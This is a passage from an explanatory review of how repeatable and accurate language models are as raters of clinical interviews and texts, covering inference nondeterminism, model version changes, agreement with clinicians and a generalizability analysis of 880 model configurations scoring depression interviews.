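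Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, which fell to zero with 32-bit numbers. Models that didn't reason at length varied by only about 2 points on the same problems. A long chain of reasoning has more points where a near-tie between possible next words can flip, and each flip can change everything written after it.

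#### Batching

Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware on purpose, but the score may also differ when someone sends the same transcript twice to the same commercial service. In a September 2025 post, "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the main cause is how busy the server is. Many people had blamed rounding combined with processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order.

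A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. The number of requests in the batch affects how the software divides up its sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. A transcript sent at noon may share a batch with dozens of other requests, and the same transcript sent at night with only a few. The arithmetic is repeatable for any given batch, but the user cannot control the batch.

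Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that their results no longer depended on batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 repeated runs then gave identical output. A team working on SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on this work and reported its tests in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). One prompt produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode, but every test in the new mode gave the same output every time. Runs in the new mode took about 34% longer on average, compared with 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version.

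A researcher with a few hundred transcripts could easily accept that slowdown, but a company serving millions of users is less likely to, particularly as it affects every user whose request is in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in throughput when a single request in a batch needed repeatable output. It proposes a method that checks and redoes only the requests that need repeatable output, and suggests that the slowdown may be why repeatable output is still used mostly for debugging and verification.

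#### Stored calculations and server software

Removing the effect of batching doesn't always make scores repeatable. Servers also save time by storing the calculations for the start of a prompt and reusing them when another prompt starts the same way. Rating prompts suit this because the same instructions and scale usually come before each transcript.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this reuse with temperature zero, a fixed seed and one request at a time. With reuse turned off, repeated runs matched in every token. With it turned on, one model's answers diverged from the freshly calculated ones in 37% of tasks when its weights (the numbers it learned in training) were stored at 16 bits, and in 82% when they were compressed to four bits, as people often do to fit a model on a small computer. The tasks had many steps, and one changed token can alter everything that follows,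 so a single-digit rating should diverge less often. On a set of school maths problems, some answers became right and others wrong, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

Scores also depend on which server program runs the model. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only this program moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared six server programs and found that which one produced the highest scores depended on the model and the test. Because researchers could pick whichever program made their results look best, the paper recommends that they choose the program before testing and report which one they used.

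#### How often the verdict changes

Ayyagari measured the combined effect on a commercial platform, running each comparison ten times on four models at temperature zero. The flip rate ranged from 0.13% for the most consistent model to 9.7% for the least consistent. The study didn't isolate the causes, so batching and stored calculations are likely but unproven explanations.

The flips were concentrated in close calls. On comparisons where the main model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ever changed its verdict, its flip rate was about 40%. Over a whole benchmark these changes mostly cancelled out, and the same chatbots came top in all ten runs. They would also mostly cancel out for a researcher comparing the average scores of two large groups of patients, but not for an individual patient who scores 9 on one run and 10 on the next.

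### Updates, retirement and pinned versions

A provider can also replace the model itself. Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version without the researcher changing anything. A study that runs for months could therefore score its texts with more than one version of the model.

Sunkavalli's essay audit compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity changed in every pair. The changes didn't follow a trend, even within one model family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored essays 45 points higher on average than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. These were openly named versions, so the audit shows how much an unannounced switch could change scores, but not how often such switches happen.

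In a long drug trial, a change like this could look like a change in the patients. If a model scored only baseline interviews before becoming harsher halfway through, every patient would seem to have got worse. The comparison between drug and placebo would still be valid because the shift would affect both groups equally, but any claim about how much patients improved would not be.

Pinning a model means requesting a specific version, usually a dated one, instead of an alias. This protects against a silent switch to a newer model, as long as the provider keeps serving the requested version, but the server software, hardware and batch can still change. In Ayyagari's study, verdicts flipped even though the platform reported the same version of each model throughout.

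Pinning also can't keep a model available. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform retired the older one during the study. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score a second set in English. The existing scores were still usable, but the model could no longer score new essays or rescore old ones.

Researchers can avoid losing access to a model when its provider retires it by downloading one with public weights and running it themselves. They can also fix the number format, process one request at a time and turn off the reuse of stored calculations. This gives them the best chance of reproducing scores exactly, but limits them to public models that their equipment can run.

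The practical safeguard for a hosted model is to rescore a fixed set of texts at intervals. Sunkavalli did this with 12 essays. In a separate simulation, rescoring 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, required about 100 essays. For clinical ratings, the number of transcripts needed would depend on the smallest shift that could change a decision about a patient.

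### Repeatability depends on the task

Shyr and colleagues ran the largest repeatability study in medicine so far. They gave three models 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 90 real cases from a programme for patients with undiagnosed diseases. Each model answered every question and case 100 times with each of five prompts, for a total of 912,000 answers. The temperature was 0.5, and the software sampled only from the 30 most likely tokens at each step.

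The answers were free text, so the researchers couldn't count matching scores. To measure how stable the meaning was across runs, they converted each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its content and calculated how similar the lists were. A possible weakness is that two answers that share most of their discussion may look similar even if they end in different diagnoses.

Shyr and colleagues' other measure uses the entropy of the token probabilities, which is zero when one token is certain and highest when all the options are equally likely. For the lost-interest item at temperature 1, the entropy is 1.74 bits out of a possible 2 for four options. They rescale entropy so that 1 means complete certainty, which would give this item 1 − 1.74/2 = 0.13. They averaged the entropy over all the tokens in an answer. The measure can reveal uncertainty between two diagnoses even if every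 run names the same one.

The earlier finding of no correlation with accuracy is based only on ChatGPT-4's answers to the exam questions, which physicians had already checked. Repeatability was uncorrelated with accuracy under four of the five prompts. Under the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, token probabilities were more stable in cases the model answered correctly.

Those results come from old models. The other two were GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model whose answers nonetheless changed least in meaning when the prompt changed. The task was also diagnosis, where an answer can be plainly wrong, which makes it a different kind of judgement from rating severity or empathy. The study therefore can't show how stable a current model would be on a therapy transcript.

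Even within one subject, the type of task can affect how closely models agree with people. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, 2026) had models mark physics work. The models ranked answers to structured questions in broadly the same order as human markers did, but there was almost no agreement on how to rank essays. Yeadon and colleagues caution that inconsistent human marking limits what such comparisons can show.

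A study of lung function tests suggests that a model's scores are not necessarily more repeatable when the rules are explicit than when the judgement is loose. In *Accuracy and reproducibility of a large language model in assessing spirometry*, Al-Otaibi, Alahmadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, reports from 150 breathing tests and asked it to put each test into one of six categories, such as normal, obstructive or restrictive. The categories have written definitions based on measured values and their normal limits, and the researchers supplied instructions and a textbook.

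ChatGPT classified every test three times. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more sets of ratings, was 0.58, and the first and third trials gave the same category for only 61% of tests. The reports contained graphs and tables rather than narrative text, and some of the variation may have come from misreading them. We can therefore infer little from this kappa about how repeatably the same model would score a depression interview, and no more from the essay audit's figure of 0.89.

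The second and third trials agreed on 79% of tests, more than either agreed with the first. Al-Otaibi and colleagues ran all three on "the same page", which may mean that the model had access to its earlier answers. If so, the trials weren't independent, and separate conversations might have agreed less. The researchers calculated accuracy from the first trial alone, in which the model matched the clinicians' category in 61% of tests. Because so many categories changed between trials, a different run could have produced a different figure.

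## How closely model ratings match clinicians' ratings

Whether a model matches clinicians depends partly on whose answer counts as correct. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), the model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this result in its review of 134 studies in which a language model evaluated medical text, usually text written by another AI system.

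Matching at least one expert is easier when the experts disagree. If three experts scored an item 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 3, a model that picked one of the four scores at random would match one of them three times out of four.

### Choosing the reference

A single expert is the cheapest reference for judging a model's ratings, but the model is marked wrong whenever it departs from that expert's mistakes or personal habits. A majority vote works for categories, though it treats a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous decision. For numerical scores, researchers often use a panel's mean, which reduces the effect of individual errors but not of errors the whole panel shares.

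Researchers who use actors as patients can fix the answers in advance, for example by scripting how many nights the patient sleeps badly. But scripted patients are probably clearer than real ones, and for less factual items the "known" answer is still the scriptwriter's judgement.

Patients' scores on a questionnaire can differ greatly from experts' ratings. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), two experts each read 187 interviews with World Trade Center responders and estimated how severe their symptoms were. The experts agreed with each other almost perfectly (ICC 0.96), but their estimates correlated only 0.44 with the responders' scores on a PTSD questionnaire. GPT-5's estimates correlated significantly better with those scores. If the experts' estimates had been the reference, any model that differed from them would have been rated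 less accurate, even where it was closer to what the responders reported.

### Why a model can agree with a panel more than the experts agree with each other

In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained annotators rated 60 chatbot replies to people who had posted about their distress on Reddit. Among other things, they rated endorsement, meaning how far the reply accepted the person's account of what had happened and who was to blame. The annotators' weighted kappa with each other was only 0.40. Two models rated the same replies, and their weighted kappas with the annotators' mean rating were 0.63 and 0.65.

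The models weren't necessarily better raters than the annotators, as Chi and colleagues point out. The mean of two experts' scores contains less noise than either expert's scores alone, so any rater will tend to agree with the mean more closely. Suppose half the variance in each expert's scores reflects real differences between cases and half is independent noise. Two such experts' scores will correlate at 0.50. A third such expert's scores will correlate at 0.58 with the mean of the first two, and at 0.63 with the mean of four other experts' scores.

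In general, if two experts correlate r with each other, another expert who is just as good will correlate with the mean of k experts at:

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation when raters have similar averages and spreads. For endorsement, r is 0.40 and k is 2, which gives 0.48, so averaging explains about a third of the gap between the annotators' 0.40 and the models' scores. The models may also have been less noisy than a single annotator, but 60 replies are too few to tell. The 95% confidence interval for the annotators' kappa ran from 0.04 to 0.64.

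The models did worse on soothing, meaning how much a reply comforted the person. The two annotators agreed with each other at 0.80, so a third annotator of the same quality should have agreed with their mean rating at about 0.84. The models reached 0.67 and 0.72.

### Leaving one rater out

A fairer test compares both the model and the human raters with a panel mean. It measures how well each human rater agrees with the mean of the others, then compares the model's agreement with the full panel mean to the range of human results.

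In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026) used this test on recorded conversations from an earlier trial of communication training. Participants had talked with standardised patients, people trained to portray a patient. The raters scored how well each participant empowered the patient, gave explicit information and showed empathy. Thirteen standardised patients had rated the conversations they took part in, and the researchers treated them as a single rater. Four others rated the video recordings. None of the human raters was acting as a clinician, so the study compares the model with trained judges of communication rather than with doctors.

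The model, GPT-5.4, had only the transcripts.

| Rater | ICC with the mean of the human raters, excluding any score of their own |
|---|---|
| Observer 1 | 0.780 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.746 |
| Observer 3 | 0.744 |
| Observer 4 | 0.638 |
| Standardised patients in the conversation | 0.633 |
| Observer 2 | 0.596 |

The model falls near the top of the human range. It had a slight advantage because it was compared with the mean of five human scores, while each human was compared with the mean of four. With raters this consistent, that advantage is only about 0.01 by the formula above.

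Hasan and colleagues rescaled each human rater's scores to a common range before comparing them, which removes much of the difference between lenient and severe raters. The ICCs therefore don't show how much those differences would affect agreement on raw scores. The researchers also tried ten configurations on these conversations and chose GPT-5.4 partly because it had the lowest average error. Choosing a model this way usually makes its error look slightly lower than it would be on new data. They then used the model for 24 clinical scenarios, but the earlier trial had covered only one, so its accuracy on the others is less certain.

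#### Adding the model to a panel of clinicians

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a system for checking whether chatbots respond safely to users who may be suicidal. They used 90 conversations between a chatbot and another AI model playing the user. Six licensed clinicians (two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists) took turns rating the conversations, with three rating each one. They judged the chatbot on five points, such as whether it asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it directed the user to human help. They rated each point as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant.

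The three clinicians' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, and it was 0.76 when Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o as a fourth rater. Alpha can stay high even if the added rater is poor, because half of the comparisons among four raters are still between the original three. The raw counts are more informative because they separate the two kinds of comparison. Clinicians disagreed with each other in 229 of 1,350 paired ratings, and GPT-4o disagreed with a clinician in 232 of 1,350. On this measure, replacing a clinician with GPT-4o would have barely changed the amount of disagreement.

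GPT-4o's alpha against the clinicians' majority rating was higher, at 0.81, but part of the increase comes from combining several clinicians' ratings into one reference.

The clinicians' majority gave the most serious rating 106 times. Of the four models Bentley and colleagues tried, the best missed 16 of these and the worst missed 24. The overall alpha doesn't show whether a typical clinician would do better, because it doesn't measure how many of these ratings one clinician would miss when judged against the others. The clinicians' most common disagreement was one calling a response best practice and another calling it potentially very harmful.

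The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that ran the study. They had trained together on the scoring guide and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Clinicians without that preparation would probably agree less with one another, and therefore less with the model. The users in the conversations were not real people, and the clinicians found their communication only "somewhat realistic".

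#### Placing a model among 108 clinicians

With many more raters, researchers can show where a model would rank among clinicians. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians watched three simulated psychiatric interviews and assessed 100 possible signs and symptoms in each. Ten models did the same from transcripts. The two best models matched an expert panel's consensus on 72% of items, which put them at the 64th percentile of the clinicians.

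Both groups had an advantage, since those models' ratings were majority votes over three runs and the clinicians had seen the patient. Raters with similar accuracy can still cause different problems in a clinic because they make different mistakes. Clinicians tended to record symptoms that weren't there, whereas models more often marked an item as impossible to assess. Even for items that could be rated from a transcript, models did this 19.4% of the time, compared with 11.4% for clinicians.

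### Hamilton scores for scripted and real patients

*A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used scripted scores as the reference. Three senior psychiatric nurses in Taiwan wrote scripts for ten patients, each with a set score on the 21-item HAM-D, and played the patients themselves. While one nurse played the patient, another rated the interview without seeing the script's scores. The researchers transcribed the Chinese recordings and gave the transcripts to GPT-4o in November 2024. The model scored each transcript three times in separate chats, and the researchers averaged the results.

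| Compared with the script | Nurses | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ICC for the total score | 0.992 | 0.974 |
| Items with perfect agreement, out of 21 | 11 | 2 |
| Errors in the total score | Within 2 points | Within 6 points |

GPT-4o gave every patient a 0 for weight loss. Some patients had higher scores in the scripts, and the nurses scored that item perfectly, so the information was presumably in the interviews. The model also added up the totals incorrectly ten times, and five times it gave a 3 on an insomnia or physical-symptom item that only goes up to 2. Ordinary software can add up the items and reject impossible scores, but it can't detect weight loss that the model has missed.

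The total-score ICC is high despite these errors because the patients' scripted totals varied widely, from 2 to 27, with a variance of about 88. In a group with a variance of 16, as in the earlier HAM-D example, the same errors would give GPT-4o an ICC of about 0.87 and the nurses an ICC of about 0.96. An error of up to 6 points is also large compared with the 2-point drug benefit in that example.

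The nurses' near-perfect result is not typical of clinicians. All three had written scripts for the set of patients they rated, so they probably shared an idea of what each score should look like. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the comparison circular. The nurses could also see faces and movement, which count towards HAM-D scores. The model also had an advantage, because its ratings were averaged over three attempts. A cleaner design would use clinicians who had no part in the scripts and give some of them only the transcripts.

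*ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 204 interviews with real patients, some from eating-disorder services and others from a depression study. Each symptom had its own prompt, and the researchers left out symptoms that a transcript can't show, such as slowed movement. The models ranked patients well, but their scores had a steady offset from the clinicians'. Their HAM-D totals correlated 0.80 to 0.85 with the clinicians' totals, while the ICC for absolute agreement was a little lower, at 0.74 to 0.80. The average error was between 3 and 4.5 points.

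Extra scoring rules raised the best absolute-agreement ICC on the depression scale to 0.844. The abstract gives 0.877, but the detailed results list that number as a correlation.

The reference score was the median of at least two raters' scores for the eating-disorder patients, but usually one rater's score for the patients in the depression study. Gemini's consistency ICC was 0.89 for the eating-disorder patients and 0.80 for the depression patients. As an explanation, Vail and colleagues suggest that the eating-disorder interviews contained more talk about symptoms. That group's less noisy reference scores could also explain some of the gap.

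A senior rater then rescored the depression-study interviews where the model and the original clinician had differed most. The model's scores differed from the senior rater's by a total of 22 points, and the original clinicians' scores differed by 26. This suggests that some of the model's apparent errors were the clinicians' mistakes, but a 4-point difference over a selected set of interviews is weak evidence that the model was the better rater.

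### Personal narratives and psychosis interviews

*From Llama to language* (2025) tested how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 score personal narratives with the SCORS-G, a system psychologists use to rate how people portray themselves and their relationships. Its eight scales run from 1 to 7 and cover qualities such as how complex the narrator's view of other people is and how the narrator handles anger. Human raters usually train for 8 to 12 weeks, and they must reach a single-rater ICC of 0.70 against master assessors' ratings before they can rate alone.

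Two psychologists turned the training manual into detailed instructions and refined them with a third model. GPT-4 and Claude 2 then used the instructions to rate 58 narratives, mostly early memories, and each just reached 0.70 on the overall score. Their averaged ratings reached 0.77, but only 0.48 or 0.56 with simpler instructions.

The psychologists had used ten of the 58 narratives to refine the instructions, so those ten weren't a fresh test. All 58 came from training materials, which may contain examples chosen to show the scoring rules clearly, so an ordinary client's story could be harder to score. But the human standard of 0.70 also comes from practice narratives, so the study supports the modest conclusion that these older models could do about as well as a newly qualified human rater on this kind of material.

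#### Two ICCs near 0.75

In interviews about early signs of psychosis, a rater has to decide whether a strange experience is a symptom, a cultural belief or a reasonable response to events. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on the first half-hour of 678 such interviews. The models scored up to 15 kinds of symptom for severity and frequency. Llama 3.3, one of the best, had an ICC with the researchers' scores of 0.74 for severity and 0.75 for frequency.

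*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores in Patients At-Risk* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2026) estimates 24 symptom scores on a different scale, the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, from interviews in the same research programme. It reports an ICC of 0.73, which is similar to Zhu and colleagues' severity ICC but applies to an average of several ratings rather than a single one. Converting it to a single-rating ICC with the Spearman–Brown formula, assuming two ratings were averaged, gives about 0.57, close to the paper's reported correlation of 0.58. Zhu and colleagues' severity ICC is slightly below the corresponding correlation of 0.80, as expected of a single-rating ICC. Agreement in the two studies therefore differed more than the reported ICCs do.

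Chen and colleagues describe their result as approaching human reliability because a 1993 study of human raters found an ICC of 0.70. That study didn't report which version of the ICC it used and involved different patients, so its figure isn't directly comparable with theirs. Zhu and colleagues compared the models' scores with researchers' scores but didn't measure how closely researchers agreed with each other on the same transcripts, so their 0.74 can't be compared with human agreement either.

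Chen and colleagues' comparison of open-ended conversations with structured interviews also depends on the measure used. When the model read open-ended conversations instead of structured interviews, its ICC fell to 0.42 and it underestimated the average total by about 10 points. Yet for the median symptom, it came within one point of the human score in 88% of open conversations, compared with 84% of structured interviews. Most symptoms in this group were absent or mild, since the average total of 38 over 24 items works out to 1.6 per item on a scale that starts at 1. The model could therefore miss a mild symptom and still be within one point.

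### Does agreement fall as the judgement becomes more subjective?

Li and colleagues found that agreement between models and experts varied widely. Raw agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83, in the 13 studies that reported it. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies. They observe that models tend to do better on well-defined tasks. For example, agreement was 0.89 for checking facts in accounts of hospital stays and 0.73 for rating counselling replies.

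More subjective tasks did not always produce lower agreement. The lowest agreement, 0.66, came from matching biomedical terms, a technical task with fine distinctions. The highest correlation with experts in the review, 0.94, came from rating behaviour on a psychosocial safety scale. These studies used different models, references and numbers of categories, so subjectivity is only one of many factors that could explain the spread.

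Comparisons within a study avoid most of that problem, and they don't show a simple decline either. In Hasan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 correlated 0.67 with the human mean on empathy but only 0.43 on being explicit, even though empathy might seem harder to judge than whether someone gave explicit information. All ten configurations had their lowest correlation on being explicit, and the researchers don't know why.

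Vail and colleagues' results show that agreement can depend heavily on the scale. On the HAM-D, Gemini's ratings correlated with clinicians' at 0.87 for suicidal thoughts but only 0.20 for psychological anxiety. For the same patients, its ratings of anxious mood on the Hamilton anxiety scale correlated with clinicians' at 0.76, so the transcripts must have contained evidence of anxiety. The low figure therefore probably has more to do with how the clinicians or the model applied the HAM-D item than with anxiety having to be inferred while suicidal thoughts are stated.

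For psychosis, the ICC for Llama's severity ratings was 0.86 for hearing things and 0.20 for erotomanic ideas, such as believing that a stranger is in love with you. Some low ICCs may reflect rare symptoms, since an ICC is unstable when nearly everyone scores 0. Unusual bodily sensations, for example, had an ICC of 0.37 and only two positive cases. Zhu and colleagues also had experts examine the 15 cases where the model's ratings differed most from the researchers'. In just over half, the model had rated an experience within the normal range, such as mistrust after something bad had happened to the person, as a symptom.

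How closely a model matches clinicians also depends on whether the text contains the evidence for a rating. Chen and colleagues found that their model was better at scoring symptoms that patients describe, such as guilt, than those that a clinician observes, such as unusual movements. This advantage was clear in structured interviews, where the interviewer had asked about many of the symptoms, but not in open conversations. Guilt is more subjective than movement, but it is easier to score from a transcript if the interviewer asks about it.

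Even a perfect model would score lower where clinicians disagree more, because its correlation with a single expert can't be higher, on average, than the square root of that expert's reliability. If the ratings of two equally reliable experts correlate at 0.81, the limit is 0.90. If they correlate at 0.40, as those of Chi and colleagues' annotators did on endorsement, the limit is about 0.63. A model's lower correlation on a subjective scale could therefore come from its errors or from noise in the expert's ratings, and researchers need the correlation between experts on the same texts to distinguish the two.

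In the study of 108 clinicians, GPT-5.1 got 81% of items right for the simulated patient with depression, 76% for mania and 60% for schizophrenia. The clinicians averaged 79%, 68% and 58%. Schizophrenia was the hardest case for both, as it was for the doctors who read Boberg and colleagues' written cases. The study used only one interview per condition, so the difficulty could come from the schizophrenia interview rather than the condition itself. The model's lower accuracy on that interview doesn't suggest that it had more trouble than the clinicians did.

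## How the choice of model, wording and answer format changes a rating

Most studies that compare models with clinicians test only a few configurations. A clinic that chose another model, or worded the request differently, might get different scores for the same patients. To measure how much the scores differ, Lin built 880 raters and had them all score the same interviews.

### One set of interviews, 880 raters

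In the interviews, 189 adults spoke to an animated interviewer that a person controlled from another room. Lin checked the ratings against the PHQ-8 answers participants had given beforehand. Of the participants, 57 (30%) had scored 10 or more, a positive screen.

Lin used 11 models with public weights, the largest with 21 billion parameters. Each model read either the participant's words alone or the whole conversation. One instruction asked it to complete the questionnaire on the participant's behalf, another to rate as an experienced psychiatrist, and a third to answer as if it were the participant. The other two, described earlier, asked it to count only explicitly reported symptoms or to use every cue.

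The model answered each item with a digit from 0 to 3, with a letter from A ("not at all") to D ("nearly every day"), or with the same letters in reverse order. Lin scored each item as either the most likely answer or the expected value, then added up the eight items. Five instructions, three formats and two scoring rules make 30 raters. Lin also had the model give the total directly as a number from 0 to 24, which adds 10 more. Using these 40 raters with two transcript views and 11 models gives 880 in all.

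Lin read the answer probabilities directly instead of drawing answers at random, so the differences between raters don't come from sampling. When Lin reran some of the prompts, rounding and batching changed only one decision in 500.

No participant got the same decision from all 880 raters. Half of the raters flagged one participant as a positive screen, although that person's PHQ-8 score was 5, well below the threshold. If a share π of the raters flags someone, two randomly chosen raters disagree about that person with a probability of about 2π(1 − π), which is 50% when the raters split evenly and 18% when they split nine to one. The average over all participants was 44%.

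Many of these raters were poor, with AUCs as low as 0.34, but removing them hardly reduced disagreement. The 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 still disagreed on 40% of participants. Lin also selected 44 raters that a careful clinic might choose without knowing their accuracy. These raters used the questionnaire or psychiatrist instruction, digits, expected values and summed items, and they disagreed on 31% of participants. Disagreement fell to 12% among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity all reached 0.70, but a clinic can't identify those raters without questionnaire answers to check them against.

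Lin fixed the main analysis in advance and ran it once on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory. Software conducted and transcribed these interviews. Raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 again disagreed on 40% of participants.

### Separating the patient from the rater

The earlier ICC example split the variance in scores into a part from patients, a part from clinicians and a remainder. Generalizability analysis does the same with several sources of variation at once, such as the model, the wording and the answer format. It needs scores for every patient under every combination of these choices.

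Suppose model X scores two patients' depression as 4 and 8, and model Y scores it as 10 and 14. Both models score the second patient 4 points higher, which is a difference between patients. Model Y scores both patients 6 points higher than model X does, which is a difference between models. If model Y had instead scored them 14 and 10, its average would still be 6 points above model X's, and each patient's average across the two models would be 9. But the models would rank the patients in opposite orders, which is an interaction between patient and model.

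With more patients and more choices, the analysis treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + patient + model + wording + format + view + interactions + remainder

It then estimates each part's variance from how much the averages differ, after subtracting the differences that the interactions and remainder would produce alone. Lin applied this to the 330 raters that summed expected values.

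| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model and answer format together (interaction) | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between participants | 10.5% |
| Participant and model together (interaction) | 8.1% |
| Wording | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Everything else | 22.0% |

The choice of model accounted for nearly three times as much variance as stable differences between participants. Even if every statistical interaction involving the participant is counted as information about the participant, the total is only 31% of the variance. In the new interviews, the model accounted for 26.2% of the variance and stable differences between participants for 13.0%.

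These shares depend on which raters go into the analysis. Kishore (2026) argues in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on the method, that a prompt that changes what the rater should measure is a different instrument, not a rewording. By that standard, some of Lin's five instructions don't belong in the same analysis, because counting only explicit symptoms measures something different from using every cue. But the differences between instructions don't explain the effect of the model. With one neutral instruction, one answer format and one transcript view, the variance due to the choice of model was still 3.0 times the variance due to differences between participants. Leaving out each developer's models in turn gave ratios from 1.9 to 6.3, so the exact ratio is less certain than the finding that the choice of model contributed more variance than the participants did.

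#### Dependability

Dependability is the share of variance in a score that comes from stable differences between patients when all other variation counts as error. It resembles the absolute-agreement ICC:

dependability = patient variance / (patient variance + error variance)

In Lin's data, the patient variance was 2.4 and the error variance of a single configuration was 20.7, so patient variance made up about 0.11 of the total (2.4 / 23.1).

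Averaging over several configurations reduces the error because the variance from each source is divided by the number of options averaged. The model variance falls from 6.9 to 0.63 with 11 models, and the wording variance falls from 1.8 to 0.36 with five instructions. The format variance falls only from 1.4 to 0.45 because there are three formats. With the smaller terms included, the total error variance is 2.1 and the dependability is 0.53. Averaging over both transcript views as well raises the dependability to 0.55.

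Like the consistency version of the ICC, the generalizability coefficient ignores errors that shift every participant's score equally. With both views averaged, it rose from 0.37 for one model, instruction and format to 0.85 when scores were averaged over all of them. The averaged scores therefore put participants in a fairly stable order, but the level of the scores still depended heavily on the raters. The order wasn't necessarily right, since the average over all 330 raters explained only 53% of the variance in participants' own PHQ-8 scores.

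Repeated runs of one configuration don't have the same benefit, because the model and wording affect every run in the same way. Kishore illustrates this with simulated ratings of requests written by English learners. Repeated runs agreed at about 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient of a single run was 0.74. Averaging five runs raised it to only 0.78, while averaging four runs spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any ratings that vary more between models than between runs.

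### Similar accuracy, different decisions

Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, two models of about the same size, ranked participants almost equally well in their typical configurations. Lin calculated what would happen if each model screened 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom had a positive PHQ-8.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Positive screens found, out of 30 | 16 | 29 |
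| Other people flagged, out of 70 | 8 | 51 |

Mistral flags 56 more people in every 100 than Qwen does, so the two models must disagree about at least that many. A clinic using Qwen would miss almost half of the positive screens, and one using Mistral would send most of its patients for further assessment. Neither clinic could predict this from published AUCs alone.

Across the 880 raters, the average amount by which a rater overestimated PHQ-8 scores (its offset) explained 91% of the variation in how many people it flagged. Near the middle of the range, a rater flagged about 13 more people per 100 for each extra point of offset. Lin notes that this relation partly follows from how the two measures are calculated, since both summarise the same scores.

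#### How many people, and which people

Two raters can disagree because they flag different numbers of people or because they pick different people. Let a be the number of people whom only the first rater flags, and b the number whom only the second flags. They disagree about a + b people, and the numbers they flag differ by |a − b|. It follows that:

a + b = |a − b| + 2 × (the smaller of a and b)

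The term |a − b| is the least disagreement possible when the raters flag different numbers of people. The other term counts the people in exchanges, where each rater flags one person the other doesn't. If Mistral flagged 21 of the 24 people Qwen flagged, a would be 3 and b would be 59. They would disagree about 62 people, 56 because their totals differ and 6 because of exchanges.

Among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, 38 percentage points of the 40% disagreement arose because some raters flagged more people than others. Only about 2 points came from exchanges, where each of two raters flagged someone the other did not. The lenient raters flagged nearly everyone the strict ones did, plus others.

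The raters may still have ranked people differently, because a rater that flags 80 people out of 100 will include most of a strict rater's choices even if it puts them in a different order. Lin therefore had each rater select the same number, its 57 highest-scoring participants. Two raters with expected-value scores and an AUC of at least 0.70 still disagreed on 18% of participants, so about 17 of the 57 people on one list would be missing from the other. When each model had one fixed configuration and raters weren't selected for accuracy, they disagreed on 25%.

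The two kinds of disagreement affected different people. At the threshold of 10, almost half of the disagreement was about participants who reported few or no symptoms. When every rater selected 57 people, raters disagreed about 9% of the participants with few or no symptoms and about a quarter of those who had screened positive. In a service with a fixed number of appointments, the choice of model would matter most to people who are likely to need an appointment.

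### Changing one choice at a time

Lin also compared pairs of raters that were identical except for one choice. The table gives the median share of participants whose decision changed.

| Choice changed | At the threshold of 10 | When selecting equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| The next size of model in the same family | 28% | 22% |
| One overall rating instead of eight summed items | 24% | 15% |
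| Unmentioned symptoms rated as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
| Whole conversation instead of the participant's words | 11% | 17% |
| Psychiatrist instruction | 7% | 8% |
| Most likely answer instead of expected value | 4% | not tested |

Reversing the letters, which has no clinical meaning, changed one decision in five. For one model, it changed the share of people flagged by 85 percentage points. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by asking for digits, which were also more accurate. The median AUC for summed items was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters in the usual order and 0.66 with reversed letters.

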